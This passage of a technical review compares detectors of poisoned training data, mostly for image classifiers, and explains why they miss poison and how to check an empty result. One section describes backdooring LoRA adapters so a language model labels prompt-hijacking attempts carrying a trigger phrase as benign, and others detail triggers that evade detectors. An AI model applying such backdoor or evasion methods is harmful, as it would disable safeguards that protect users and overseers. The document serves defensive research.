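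SCR found at least 98% of the poisoned samples in all 30 tests. Every other detector fell below 80% on at least one attack in each dataset.

### What each trigger leaves behind

A blended trigger adds the same picture to every poisoned image, which tends to move the images' features in the same direction. Feature-based detectors look for this kind of shift. Eight of the nine detectors found more than 90% of the poison in the blended attack on CIFAR-10.

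A patch changes few pixels, but the network relies on it so heavily that switching off some neurons rarely changes the prediction. PSBD, which uses dropout, therefore found all of the BadNets poison, but it found only 2.6% of the SIG poison and 0.2% of the BAAT poison. SIG and BAAT are clean-label attacks, so the network can classify a poisoned image partly from its natural content, and the network's confidence under dropout probably falls about as much as it does for a clean image.

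The result for LC supports this explanation. LC is also a clean-label attack, but as Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker first distorts the images towards other classes. The network therefore has to depend on the trigger again, and PSBD found 96% of the poisoned samples.

The mismatch between image and label is another weakness of dirty-label poison. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) associates dirty-label attacks with label checks and clean-label attacks with inspection of internal features. The CIFAR-10 results partly fit this division. AGPD found at least 70% of the poison in all eight dirty-label attacks but none in three of the four clean-label attacks. Beatrix, which uses feature products, found about 90% or more in all four clean-label attacks and did worst on TaCT and Adap-Blend.

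Those two attacks use cover samples, and SCAn did not identify the attacked class in any of the six tests. PSBD performed adequately on CIFAR-10 but detected at most 10% of the poisoned samples on the other two datasets.

SCR still found the poison, but it also flagged more clean images. Its false positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 5.9% for TaCT and 3.6% for Adap-Blend, compared with 1.0% for BadNets. If all the false positives were in the attacked class, SCR removed almost 60% of that class's clean images under TaCT and about 35% under Adap-Blend.

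Confusion training's results are harder to explain by trigger type because they vary between datasets for the same trigger. For WaNet, the method found 97% of the poison on CIFAR-10, none on CIFAR-100 and nearly all on Tiny ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it found 100% of the blended poison and none of the BPP poison. Random labels might obscure BPP's subtle changes in colour shade during training, but that alone does not explain why the method found 99% of the BPP poison on Tiny ImageNet.

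Its class-screening step is a more likely cause. In the failed BPP test on CIFAR-10, it flagged about 770 clean images and no poisoned ones, as expected if it had searched the wrong class.

Attackers can also make a familiar trigger harder to detect by choosing which images to poison. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2023) studied attacks that poison images near the decision boundary between their own class and the target class. After the attacker adds the trigger, these images tend to lie closer to the target class in the network's feature space than randomly chosen ones do, so they look less like outliers. The resulting backdoors were slightly weaker than those from random selection when there was no defence, but they usually survived defences better.

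### When the amount of poison matters more than the trigger

Yang and colleagues used different poisoning rates for different attacks, so a difference in detection between two attacks isn't always due to the trigger. On CIFAR-10, SCAn identified the attacked class in all four attacks with 5% poison, but in only one of the eight with 1% or 2%.

The poison's share of the target class matters even more. With 1% BPP poison, SCAn failed on CIFAR-10 but found 99% of the poison on CIFAR-100. The attacker poisoned 500 images in both cases. The target class had about 5,000 clean images in CIFAR-10 and only about 500 in CIFAR-100, which made the poisoned images much easier to detect in CIFAR-100.

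SPECTRE has the opposite problem, because it assumes that poisoned samples are a minority. In the blended attack on CIFAR-100, its rates correspond to flagging about 100 poisoned images and 400 clean ones. The class was split roughly in half between poisoned and clean images, and SPECTRE apparently mistook the clean ones for the outliers.

Some of SPECTRE's higher scores are about what random selection from the target class would achieve. Yang and colleagues gave SPECTRE the target class and the number of poisoned samples. With 5% poison on CIFAR-100, the target class holds 2,500 poisoned images and about 500 clean ones, so picking 2,500 at random from that class would find about 83% of the poison. SPECTRE found between 82% and 83% in the three attacks at that rate, which they count as successful detection because it exceeds 80%.

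*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) found a similar reversal in CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. At low poisoning rates, poisoned samples tended to score higher than clean ones on LID, a score based on how the data spread out around a sample. At a 10% poisoning rate, the AUROC was 0.0, meaning that every poisoned sample scored lower than every clean one. A defender following the usual rule of removing high-scoring samples would have deleted clean samples instead of poisoned ones.

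### Warps, hidden text and Narcissus

Lin and colleagues tested RPP and twelve other detectors on balanced CIFAR-10 with ten attacks. Four of the detectors are new to this report. RE searches for the smallest change that moves one class into another, MSPC refines the brightness scaling of SCALE-UP, BBCaL applies random disturbances, and TED tracks how a sample's position relative to others changes from layer to layer.

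The table gives the TPR for eight of the attacks and the average FPR over all ten, in per cent.

| Detector | BadNets | Blend | ISSBA | WaNet | SIG | Sleeper Agent | Adap-Blend | Narcissus | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93 | 92 | 46 | 60 | 61 | 61 | 84 | 12 | 8 |
| Activation clustering | 98 | 96 | 51 | 23 | 79 | 46 | 88 | 9 | 11 |
| RE | 92 | 91 | 80 | 79 | 64 | 66 | 81 | 14 | 10 |
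| ABL | 86 | 90 | 53 | 79 | 85 | 20 | 50 | 2 | 5 |
| Confusion training | 94 | 95 | 95 | 93 | 92 | 82 | 87 | 22 | 10 |
| ASSET | 90 | 83 | 91 | 93 | 87 | 53 | 80 | 92 | 14 |
| SCALE-UP | 100 | 77 | 93 | 84 | 99 | 45 | 80 | 67 | 21 |
| MSPC | 92 | 95 | 90 | 95 | 91 | 79 | 84 | 82 | 19 |
| BBCaL | 99 | 97 | 100 | 90 | 98 | 91 | 73 | 87 | 12 |
| STRIP | 99 | 84 | 49 | 13 | 94 | 23 | 88 | 0 | 17 |
| TED | 100 | 94 | 94 | 93 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 92 | 10 |
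| IBD-PSC | 99 | 98 | 99 | 96 | 87 | 69 | 87 | 93 | 10 |
| RPP | 99 | 99 | 95 | 94 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 96 | 9 |

Detection of WaNet, which warps the image slightly, depends on whether the method disturbs the image or the model. STRIP mixes other pictures into the image and found only 13% of the poisoned samples, probably because the mixing hides a slight warp that has no bright pattern of its own. IBD-PSC leaves the image unchanged, amplifies the model's parameters instead, and found 96%.

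Images poisoned with ISSBA share no fixed pattern, and the spectral method and activation clustering detected only about half of them. But the network learns to assign all these images to one class, and most detectors that test how hard that prediction is to change found at least 90% of them.

Sleeper Agent alters the training images, without adding the trigger, so that training on them pushes the network in much the same direction as training on triggered images would. This explains the low scores of STRIP and SCALE-UP, which rely on a visible trigger dominating the prediction. RPP's 95%, with an FPR of 16%, is more surprising because these images contain no trigger that could resist noise.

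The detectors differ most on Narcissus. Six of the thirteen, including both older feature-based methods, found less than a quarter of the poisoned samples. The trigger looks like the target class to a model, so the features of poisoned and clean images probably overlap. The same property should make predictions on poisoned images very stable, which suits RPP, TED and IBD-PSC. But predictions on clean images can be just as stable, and the FPR for Narcissus was 20% for RPP and 25% for IBD-PSC. ASSET did better overall, with a TPR of 92% and an FPR of 4%.

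### Larger triggers are easier to find

Lin and colleagues also varied the size of the trigger on handwritten digits (MNIST), with 0.3% of the data poisoned. They measured size on the same distance scale as the certified radius, which varies with the trigger. A size of 6 is equivalent to turning 36 black pixels white, and a size of 8 to turning 64. They ran RPP only where the attack success rate exceeded 50%.

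| Trigger size | Balanced data: ASR | Balanced data: TPR | Uneven data: ASR | Uneven data: TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35.6% | – | 52.1% | 73.8% |
| 4 | 39.2% | – | 100% | 87.5% |
| 6 | 52.3% | 73.1% | 100% | 95.2% |
| 8 | 90.5% | 97.2% | 100% | 100% |

On balanced data, the network also learned the larger trigger better, so either the trigger's size or how well it was learned could explain the higher TPR. The results on uneven data, where the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest, help separate these effects. On that data, the backdoor always worked at sizes 4, 6 and 8, but the TPR rose from 87.5% to 100% as the trigger grew, while the FPR stayed between 10% and 11%. A larger trigger therefore seems to help RPP detect poisoned samples even after the network has fully learned the trigger.

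### The same detector in two papers

Confusion training is the only detector that appears in both comparisons. The two papers share six attacks on CIFAR-10, with these results (TPR / FPR):

| Attack | Yang and colleagues | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.2% / 4.0% | 93.9% / 8.7% |
| Blended | 100% / 1.0% | 95.2% / 6.3% |
| ISSBA | 98.2% / 1.9% | 95.2% / 11.0% |
| WaNet | 96.8% / 3.2% | 92.6% / 9.5% |
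| SIG | 99.4% / 3.3% | 92.0% / 19.6% |
| Adap-Blend | 0% / 5.6% | 86.7% / 6.5% |

The two papers report fairly similar TPRs except for Adap-Blend, but the second paper's FPR is at least twice as high in five of the six rows. Architecture is unlikely to explain much of these differences, because one team used ResNet-18 and the other used a close variant.

Differences in poisoning rate are a more likely explanation. Yang and colleagues poisoned 1% or 5% of the data in these six attacks, while Lin and colleagues used 0.3% in several of their CIFAR-10 experiments. Such differences also make it hard to compare results in research on detecting backdoored models. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) attributes the low detection rates it reports to a deliberately low poisoning rate, and notes that the original papers on the competing methods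 used much higher rates.

The same attack name can also refer to different triggers. Lin and colleagues use a chessboard pattern as their "BadNets" trigger, whereas the usual version is a small white square.

Tuning probably favours a detector when its own designers run the comparison. Lin and colleagues ran the other detectors with the settings those detectors' designers recommended, and Yang and colleagues gave every detector that needs clean data 30 samples per class. Both choices are reasonable, but designers can choose their own detector's settings while looking at similar attacks, an advantage competing methods don't get. SCR and RPP each had the highest average TPR in their own designers' comparison.

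Both papers also leave out weak backdoors. Yang and colleagues' main comparison includes only attacks with an ASR above 80%, and Lin and colleagues required 90%. A backdoor that works half the time would still worry most defenders, but these tables don't show which methods would detect it. The cutoff also removed COMBAT, LC and SIG from the CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet tests, so BAAT is the only clean-label attack on those datasets.

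### An attack with twenty poisoned images

Researchers who introduce attacks have the opposite incentive, since they want detectors to fail. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang et al., 2026) presents a clean-label attack, and some of its authors also worked on SCR. The trigger makes neighbouring pixels alternately slightly lighter and darker, by at most 10 steps out of 255 on CIFAR-10.

They chose the pattern by asking which small change would stand out most from natural variation. If Σ describes how natural images vary, the best trigger δ maximises

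δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

with a limit on the change to each pixel value. The inverse, Σ⁻¹, gives the most weight to directions in which natural images vary least. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so natural images vary little in the direction of a checkerboard. The attacker can work this out without training a model or seeing any data.

On CIFAR-10, 20 poisoned images (0.04% of the dataset and 0.4% of the target class) gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 95.7%. The same trigger changed a clean network's prediction to the target class only 5.2% of the time. With the same number of poisoned images and the same limit on pixel changes, SIG and Narcissus both had ASRs below 1%.

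The attack doesn't always work with so few images. On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, it needed 520 images, or 40% of the target class, and a stronger trigger to reach an 84% success rate. With 20 images on CIFAR-10, its success rate against a small vision transformer was only 36%.

Yang and colleagues tested several detectors on the 20 CIFAR-10 images:

| Detector | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
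| PoisonSpot | 5.0% | 73.8% |
| ASSET | 25.0% | 38.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 0% | 15% |
| Confusion training | 0% | 1.6% |

PoisonSpot, a 2025 detector for clean-label attacks, tracks how each sample's gradients affect sensitive parameters during training and compares them with the gradients of trusted clean samples. A score near 1 is suspicious. Here the clean images varied so much that most scored between 0.4 and 0.95, and both of PoisonSpot's automatic thresholds fell inside that range. It flagged about 36,900 clean images and, on average, one of the 20 poisoned ones.

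The spread of clean scores explains the false alarms, but not all of the misses. Flagging 73.8% of the images at random would have caught about 15 of the 20 poisoned ones, more than PoisonSpot caught. PoisonSpot must have rated the poisoned images as less suspicious than most clean ones, perhaps because they are correctly labelled and easy to fit. The other three detectors in the table also did worse than random flagging at the same rate.

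The tiny number of poisoned images is itself a serious obstacle for the feature-based methods. When 0.4% of a class is poisoned, the spectral method's guarantee holds only if the clean and poisoned centres are almost 39 standard deviations apart. SCR's tests don't include Checkerboard, and all of them poisoned at least about 9% of the target class, so its high scores don't show whether it would find these images.

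Defending would be easier for someone who knew the trigger pattern. Yang and colleagues measured how much of the checkerboard pattern each incoming image contained and subtracted it, which cut the attack success rate (ASR) to 50%. A defender could probably use the same measurement to find the poisoned training images, but would have to find all of them, because a single poisoned image was enough for an ASR of 74%.

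## Why a detector can flag no samples

When Yang and colleagues ran SCR, their residual-based detector, on three datasets without poison, it correctly flagged nothing. But a detector can also flag nothing in a heavily poisoned dataset. The defender sees only the list of flagged samples and cannot calculate the TPR or FPR, so they cannot tell the two cases apart.

A detector can also flag many clean samples and no poisoned ones. The table gives an example of each outcome, taken from the SCR paper, with counts calculated from the published rates.

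| Test | Poisoned images present | Poisoned images flagged | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR on unpoisoned CIFAR-100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AGPD on CIFAR-100 with a frequency-domain trigger | 2,500 | 0 | About 14 |
| FLARE on CIFAR-10 with the clean-label attack BAAT | 500 | 0 | About 10,000 |

Deleting the images on FLARE's long list would remove a fifth of the clean data and none of the poisoned images, even though the list looks like a successful detection.

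A detector can flag more samples in clean data than in poisoned data. Tamang trained five models on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 with different random seeds. Activation clustering flagged no images with three of the models, but flagged 1,731 and 1,499 with the other two. Tamang could not explain the difference. When 5,000 of the 50,000 images were poisoned, the same method flagged none in any of the five runs.

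### The preliminary model has not learned the backdoor

A detector may flag no samples simply because the preliminary model hasn't learned the trigger. When Lin and colleagues varied the length of RPP's preliminary training on CIFAR-10, they also measured how well each model had learned the BadNets trigger.

| Training data | Measure | 20 epochs | 50 epochs | 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal class sizes | ASR | 82.9% | 93.7% | 98.8% |
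| | TPR | 88.1% | 96.0% | 98.5% |
| Largest class 200 times the smallest | ASR | 84.6% | 94.2% | 100% |
| | TPR | 72.2% | 81.9% | 84.3% |

Shorter training made RPP miss more poisoned samples, but RPP always flagged some samples. Even the least-trained models had learned the backdoor fairly well, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a model has barely learned it.

In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters, small sets of added weights that specialise an existing language model, to recognise prompts that try to hijack an AI system. The poisoned examples were hijacking prompts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign".

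Lelle's detector tests a finished adapter, not its training data. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of hijacking prompts and measures how often the adapter labels the result benign. For an adapter trained on clean data, the highest rate for any phrase was 2%. The highest rate was also 2% for an adapter trained with five poisoned examples, and its backdoor never worked. With 25 poisoned examples, both the highest rate and the attack success rate were 100%.

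Lelle counts the low score for the adapter trained with five poisoned examples as correct, because that adapter has no working backdoor. This is reasonable for someone deciding whether to use the adapter, but less reassuring for someone deciding whether to train on the data. The adapters above were for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but on a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family, five poisoned examples gave an attack success rate of 58%.

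A defender who saves money by inspecting data with a small model could therefore miss poison that a larger model would learn. The adapter's rank, which limits how much the adapter can change the model, also matters. With 25 poisoned examples, adapters of half the usual rank had an average attack success rate of only 52.8%.

Lin and colleagues argue that if the preliminary model has a low attack success rate (ASR), the attack hasn't produced an effective backdoor at that level of poisoning. But this conclusion holds for the final model only if the final model learns the trigger no better than the preliminary one.

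The detection procedure can also stop a model from learning the backdoor. Confusion training flagged none of the poisoned samples in the clean-label attack Checkerboard, and Yang and colleagues suggest that its random labels kept the model from learning the faint trigger. The method also picked the wrong target class in that test, so the result doesn't show whether the unlearned trigger alone would have caused the failure.

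### No class passes the screening test

If a detector screens classes first and selects none for further checking, it flags no samples, even if the poisoned samples would have been easy to find within their class.

The model had clearly learned the Checkerboard backdoor on CIFAR-10, but two detectors gave the target class low anomaly scores. Beatrix, which examines products of features, gave it 1.30, far below the threshold of about 7.39. On 100 classes of ImageNet, the Beatrix score was 0.53. SCAn, which looks for two groups within a class, uses the same threshold and gave scores of 0.48 on CIFAR-10 and 0.31 on ImageNet.

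The misses were by a wide margin. Beatrix would need a threshold more than 80% lower to flag the CIFAR-10 target class, and it would then probably flag some clean classes too.

Poison may leave a trace even when the class score is low. Yang and colleagues made two-dimensional plots of the features that Beatrix uses. On CIFAR-10, poisoned images largely overlapped with clean images of the target class. On the ImageNet photographs, the two groups lay in somewhat different regions, even though the class score was lower than on CIFAR-10. Such plots can distort distances, so this is only weak evidence that a different test would have worked.

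SCAn's results can depend heavily on its class test. In the comparison with SCR, it failed to identify the attacked class in 13 of 30 tests. In the other 17, it found at least 90% of the poisoned samples with an FPR that rounded to zero. Its average TPR on CIFAR-10 was 40% because each failure counted as zero, although no single test had a TPR close to 40%.

SCR's class test can fail in the same way, which probably explains why SCR flagged nothing on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet when it compared each sample with only its nearest clean reference. A single reference is a poor match for most samples, so the residuals of clean classes probably became noisy enough to hide the attacked class.

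### The poisoned cluster is too large or too scattered

After activation clustering splits a class, Tamang flags the smaller cluster only if it contains at most 35% of the class. This assumes that poisoned samples are a clear minority.

Suppose the target class originally makes up a share q of the dataset, and the attacker relabels images from other classes as the target class. If these images make up a share p of the dataset, the poisoned share of the target class is

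p / (q + p)

Each CIFAR-10 class has a q of 10%, so at a poisoning rate of 10%, the poisoned share is 0.10/0.20, or 50%, well above the limit.

| Dataset | Poisoning rate | Poisoned share of target class | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0% |
| Chest X-rays | 10% | 28% | 99.5% |

The X-ray dataset had the same poisoning rate as the third CIFAR-10 test, but its target class was larger before poisoning, so the poisoned samples stayed below the limit.

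If the clusters match the clean and poisoned groups exactly, the rule works only while the number of poisoned images is at most 0.54 times the number of clean images in the class. That limit is about 2,700 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 images per class, and about 270 on CIFAR-100, which has 500. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by adding more poisoned images. With more than about 9,300 of them on CIFAR-10, the clean images would fall below the 35% limit, and the detector would flag those instead.

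Tamang confirmed that half of the target class was poisoned and that the detector flagged none of the 50,000 images, but he did not inspect the clusters. He therefore describes the size rule as an unconfirmed explanation that is consistent with the results. There are always two clusters, and the detector flags the smaller one unless it exceeds 35%, so the rule as described must have blocked the flags. It is unknown whether the blocked cluster contained the poison. In the X-ray tests, a blocked cluster probably would have contained it, since the detector flagged between 466 and 471 of the 471 poisoned images and no clean ones.

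Poisoned samples can also be too scattered to form a cluster. FLARE uses a clustering algorithm that finds dense groups and treats isolated points as noise, which FLARE then labels as clean. FLARE detected none of the Checkerboard poison. Yang and colleagues explain that the trigger is weak and the images behind it are varied, so the poisoned samples scatter among the features of ordinary images.

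### One class is much larger than the others

Uneven class sizes can also hide poisoned samples. Lin and colleagues shrank nine of the ten classes of handwritten digits in MNIST and left one class large. They then added a BadNets trigger to some images from the small classes and relabeled those images as the large class. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. The table shows the true positive rate and false positive rate (TPR / FPR) for three detectors.

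| Imbalance ratio | Activation clustering | ASSET | SCALE-UP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 61.8% / 10.4% | 88.1% / 38.0% | 98.9% / 17.5% |
| 10 | 57.2% / 8.9% | 97.5% / 53.1% | 100% / 56.8% |
| 100 | 31.5% / 0.8% | 33.3% / 52.7% | 100% / 84.3% |
| 200 | 0.1% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 0.1% / 0.2% |

At a class imbalance ratio of 200, all three detectors flagged almost no samples. The attack also becomes easier on such data. In a related MNIST experiment with very uneven classes, poisoning 0.3% of the images was enough to push the attack success rate above 95%.

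According to Lin and colleagues, activation clustering can fail to flag any samples because it tends to form clusters of similar size, while poison makes up only a tiny share of the large class. At a poisoning rate of 0.3%, poison makes up about 3% of the target class in balanced MNIST, but only 0.3% at an imbalance ratio of 200.

The k-means algorithm chooses the split that most reduces the variance within clusters. If the clean features follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s in some direction, cutting the class in half reduces the variance by about 0.64s². Separating a poisoned share ε, whose centre is Δ away from the clean one, reduces it by ε(1 − ε)Δ². Separating the poison is therefore the better split only if Δ exceeds 2.7s with 10% poison, or 14.6s with 0.3% poison. Below that threshold, the algorithm splits the clean images roughly in half, and a cluster-size rule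 would flag neither half.

The ASSET detector tries to raise the loss on poisoned samples while training on small batches. Lin and colleagues point out that many batches contain little or no poison, so it's hard to decide how many samples in each batch are suspicious. With 0.3% poison, about 68% of batches of 128 images would contain none.

That can't be the whole explanation, because the same poisoning rate gives the same share of empty batches when the classes are equal. A smaller dataset also has fewer batches per epoch, so the model has fewer chances to learn from the poison. But neither point explains why the FPR fell from 52.7% to zero between ratios of 100 and 200.

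On uneven data, the model tends to predict the largest class whatever the image shows, so its predictions for clean images also stay the same when SCALE-UP brightens them. Lin and colleagues say this causes false alarms, which fits the rise in FPR to 84.3% at a ratio of 100 but doesn't explain the drop to 0.2% at a ratio of 200.

One possible reason is that almost every image reached the highest possible score. If the threshold also rose to that maximum, no image could exceed it. The published results don't include the raw scores needed to check this.

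The collapse also depends on the dataset and the trigger. On CIFAR-10 at a ratio of 200, SCALE-UP flagged 67.3% of BadNets samples and 54.1% of clean samples, but it flagged no samples with SIG's striped trigger. At the same ratio, confusion training detected no poisoned samples in any of ten attacks. It flagged nothing in four of them, but with Narcissus it flagged 15.7% of the clean images.

RPP held up better, though it also deteriorated. These are its averages over ten attacks on CIFAR-10:

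| Imbalance ratio | 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | 95% | 91% | 86% | 71% | 59% |
| FPR | 9% | 11% | 11% | 13% | 13% |

At a ratio of 200, the TPR ranged from 41.5% for Adap-Blend to 83.3% for BadNets. RPP scores each sample separately, so it doesn't require the poisoned samples to form a visible group within their class. But it still depends on the model's predictions, which are biased towards the largest class.

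Lin and colleagues also trained the model with a correction for class size. At a ratio of 200, the correction lowered RPP's FPR for BadNets from 14.3% to 10.4% and left its TPR almost unchanged at 83.0%. They report this only for RPP, so the correction might still help detectors that rely more on class statistics.

### The threshold is out of reach

A detector can fail to flag any samples because it has too few clean samples to compare them with. With n clean samples, a standard conformal p-value can't fall below 1/(n + 1), so nothing is flagged if the cutoff is lower than that. SCR has no such hard limit, but its threshold rises steeply when clean samples are scarce. Its formula needs at least two per class, and with only two, a sample would have to score about 39 estimated standard deviations above the clean average to be flagged.

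A set of 100 clean samples can also be too small if the defender corrects for testing many images at once. Suppose a dataset has 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned, and every poisoned image looks more suspicious than all 100 clean samples. Each poisoned image then gets the lowest possible p-value, 1/101, or about 0.0099. About 490 ordinary images will get the same value by chance.

Suppose the defender wants at most 10% of the flags to be wrong on average and uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard method for this. To flag the 990 most suspicious images, the procedure requires their p-values to be no higher than 0.1 × 990/50,000, or about 0.002. Their p-values are five times too high, and flagging a longer list doesn't help. The procedure therefore flags nothing, even though the detector has ranked the poison perfectly.

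With 999 clean samples, the lowest possible p-value is 0.001. About 550 images would reach it, and the limit for 550 flags is 0.0011, so the procedure would flag all 500 poisoned images and about 50 clean ones. RPP makes no such correction, which is one reason it can work with 100 clean samples, but it also causes many more false alarms.

### Checking an empty result

None of these researchers tested a full procedure for checking a result with no flagged samples, but the failures they measured suggest several checks, most of which take little extra work.

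When a detector flags nothing, the defender can inspect the scores it computed before applying the threshold. If the detector screens classes, the scores show whether any class came close to the threshold. For activation clustering, the sizes of the two clusters show whether the size rule prevented a flag. An even split isn't suspicious by itself, so the defender would still need the slower reclassification test. If the detector scores samples individually, many scores tied at the maximum or minimum suggest that the threshold can't separate the samples.

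A detector's raw scores can't separate poisoned samples from clean ones if what it measures is similar in both. On Checkerboard, IBD-PSC, which amplifies the model's parameters, flagged 2.7% of the poisoned images and 5.2% of the clean ones. Yang and colleagues found that amplification changed the model's confidence similarly for both groups, so moving the threshold would have helped little.

The defender can loosen the class test by examining the samples in the highest-scoring class even though it didn't pass. This could help if the attacked class narrowly failed the test. It will also produce many false alarms, as removing the class test did for SCR, so the flagged samples are candidates for closer inspection, not automatic deletion. This check also fails if the attacked class doesn't rank near the top.

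Repeating the preliminary training with another random seed, for longer, or with a larger network might reveal a backdoor that the first model didn't learn. A second detector helps most if it relies on a different signal. In Tamang's test with 10% poison, combining activation clustering with the spectral method did no better than the spectral method alone, because activation clustering had flagged nothing.

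The defender can plant known poison by copying the dataset, adding samples with their own trigger to the copy and running the whole procedure on it. In the closest published example, Lelle included the real trigger among the 21 test phrases to check that the detector responded when it should.

The defender can measure the attack success rate of a trigger they planted, but not of an unknown one. If the preliminary model hasn't learned the planted trigger, it may need more training or more capacity, or the defender may have planted too few samples. If the model has learned the trigger but the detector misses the planted samples, the fact that it originally flagged nothing is only weak evidence that the data is clean.

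Planting poison in several separate runs, with a different target class each time, is better than planting a large amount once, because samples in the same run tend to succeed or fail together, as SCAn's results show. Ten successes in ten independent runs would show, with 95% confidence, that the detector succeeds at least 74% of the time on this kind of poison. For RPP on CIFAR-10, ten runs would take about four hours on the A100 graphics card that Lin and colleagues used.

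The planted samples should vary in trigger, number and labelling, because success with one kind of poison may not carry over to another. When Lelle removed every phrase that mentioned an RFC, one of the detector's two scores missed five of the 30 poisoned adapters and the other missed four. All the missed adapters were trained with 15 to 19 poisoned examples and had learned the backdoor only partly. An image detector that finds 500 planted images with a white square could still miss 20 correctly labelled ones with a faint checkerboard, so at least one run should use a small number of clean-label samples.
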